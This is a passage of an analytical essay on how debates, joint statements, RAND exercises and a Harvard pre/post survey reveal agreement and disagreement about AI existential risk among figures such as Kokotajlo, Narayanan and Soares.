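Ball and Kokotajlo recommended transparency partly because it had fewer drawbacks than other rules and more people were likely to support it. That makes it a sensible place to start, but their agreement on it is little evidence of what they would agree on for stricter rules. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* later named both men as advocates of transparency. Ball was by then working at the White House. Kokotajlo then accepted disclosure of safety measures and protection for whistleblowers again in his joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor.

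Kokotajlo and Narayanan's exchanges also show that how much two sides seem to agree depends heavily on the format. Before they signed the joint statement, they debated in public in Bankless' *AI DEBATE*, which was advertised as a clash between runaway superintelligence and normal technology. Audiences could easily think after the debate that the two had almost nothing in common, and after reading the statement's list of eleven points that they agreed about most things. Both impressions would be misleading, because a debate needs disagreement to be worth watching and a joint statement leaves out whatever one side won't sign.

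The format of an exchange does not completely determine its result. Patel had expected Kokotajlo and Erdil to debate, but they agreed more than he expected. They had given probabilities for the same event, which showed that neither thought the other's view absurd. Kokotajlo also corrected Patel's introduction, which said that Kokotajlo expected AI to kill everyone within a few years. He said people would probably lose control to misaligned AI unless they slowed the companies down substantially. Forecasts can show both agreement and disagreement, as long as both people are forecasting the same thing under the same conditions.

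*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) looks for points of agreement without bringing the opponents together. It argues that to benefit from AI, humanity needs a way of living with it that leaves people with real control over their lives, and enough stability between rival powers to make that possible. People in both camps might accept this, but the paper is an analysis by five authors at RAND, an American research organisation, so it can't show that they do.

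Another RAND project comes closer to a test. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants discuss an imaginary AI crisis with a simulated National Security Advisor. If people with very different estimates of the risk gave the same advice in such an exercise, their disagreement would matter less for policy than it seems to. People who had signed the same general principles might also disagree as soon as they had to act on them.

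### Do newcomers move more than experts?

Most participants in these exercises had already thought about AI for years. In March 2026, Soares spoke to a much more mixed audience at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes the event. About 180 people heard a 13-minute talk, then a 35-minute conversation in which Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, raised counterarguments, and then questions from the audience.

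In the same survey before and after, 89 people estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven ranges, and the researchers used the midpoints to calculate averages. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved to a higher range, 6 moved to a lower one and 54 stayed in the same range.

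| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One other person had heard nothing at all. There was a moderate correlation of −0.38 between familiarity and change. The newcomers also became noticeably more confident in their answers. Only two of the self-described experts changed their answers, so the experts' average fall could easily be due to chance.

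This seems at first to fit the expert exercises, since the 2023 skeptics already knew the arguments and hardly changed their views. It also makes Scott Alexander's suspicion about the tournament more plausible, since people who have barely encountered an argument may well respond to it. People who know the argument may keep their views simply because they have already taken it into account.

But the two studies measured very different things. The lowest range in the Harvard survey was "under 5%", so it would have recorded no change in any of the eleven skeptics in the 2023 study, who all began and ended below that. The Harvard newcomers were also not skeptics. People at every level of familiarity arrived with similar estimates, already far above those of most AI researchers.

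The question also required the Harvard audience to assume that the companies would face little interference. That assumption excluded society's response to AI, which had most reassured the concerned group in 2023.

Soares, the speaker, also co-authored the study, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. Nobody polled the audience again a month later, so it isn't clear whether the change lasted. A fairer comparison would give a similar audience an equally good speaker who thinks the risk is tiny. If newcomers moved just as far in the other direction, the Harvard result would mostly show how persuasive a first talk can be.

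### Who has been missing?

The 2023 study recruited from the two ends of opinion and included hardly anyone in between. Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5%, which lies between the two groups' estimates. People with views in that range might be easier to persuade, or better at explaining each side to the other.

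People who dismiss catastrophic risk outright are also rare in these exercises. Someone who considers it science fiction has little reason to spend 80 hours discussing it, and would probably refuse to sign a statement that treats alignment as a serious unsolved problem. So these exercises probably make the AI debate as a whole look less divided than it is.

Critics who focus on present harms, such as surveillance or discrimination by automated systems, are missing for a different reason, which may be that they object to the question. An exercise limited to extinction by 2100 either counts people who think AI is already doing serious damage as skeptics or leaves them out. Kapoor and Narayanan represent some of these concerns, but they can't speak for everyone who has them. The absence of these critics could also hide agreement, since many of them might support the same transparency rules as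 Ball and Kokotajlo, though for other reasons.

The same people keep taking part in these exchanges. Kokotajlo wrote the article with Ball, signed the joint statement and debated Kapoor, Narayanan and Erdil. Jane Street, a trading firm that hosted a debate between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson in 2011, planned another for October 2026 with Kokotajlo, Erdil and two others, according to a sponsor's notice in *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026). Familiarity probably improves these conversations, but the overlap means their results are not independent. Three agreements that all involve Kokotajlo are weaker evidence of a general consensus than three agreements between six different people.

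The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year panel that includes AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Broader surveys like this one help in part, but they can't replace meetings, because people who answer a survey don't have to understand each other or agree on anything.

American organisations ran or published all the exercises in the table, which matters most for the agreements about international policy. Yuan (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, introduced a Chinese translation of the RAND paper at Fudan University in Shanghai. The editors were most struck by RAND's claim that the United States and China both want to avoid futures in which they can no longer decide their own fate. They said the views were RAND's alone, so the translation shows interest rather than agreement. Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed that the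 United States should stop antagonising China if it will need a global treaty on superintelligence, but neither could say on China's behalf what terms it would accept.
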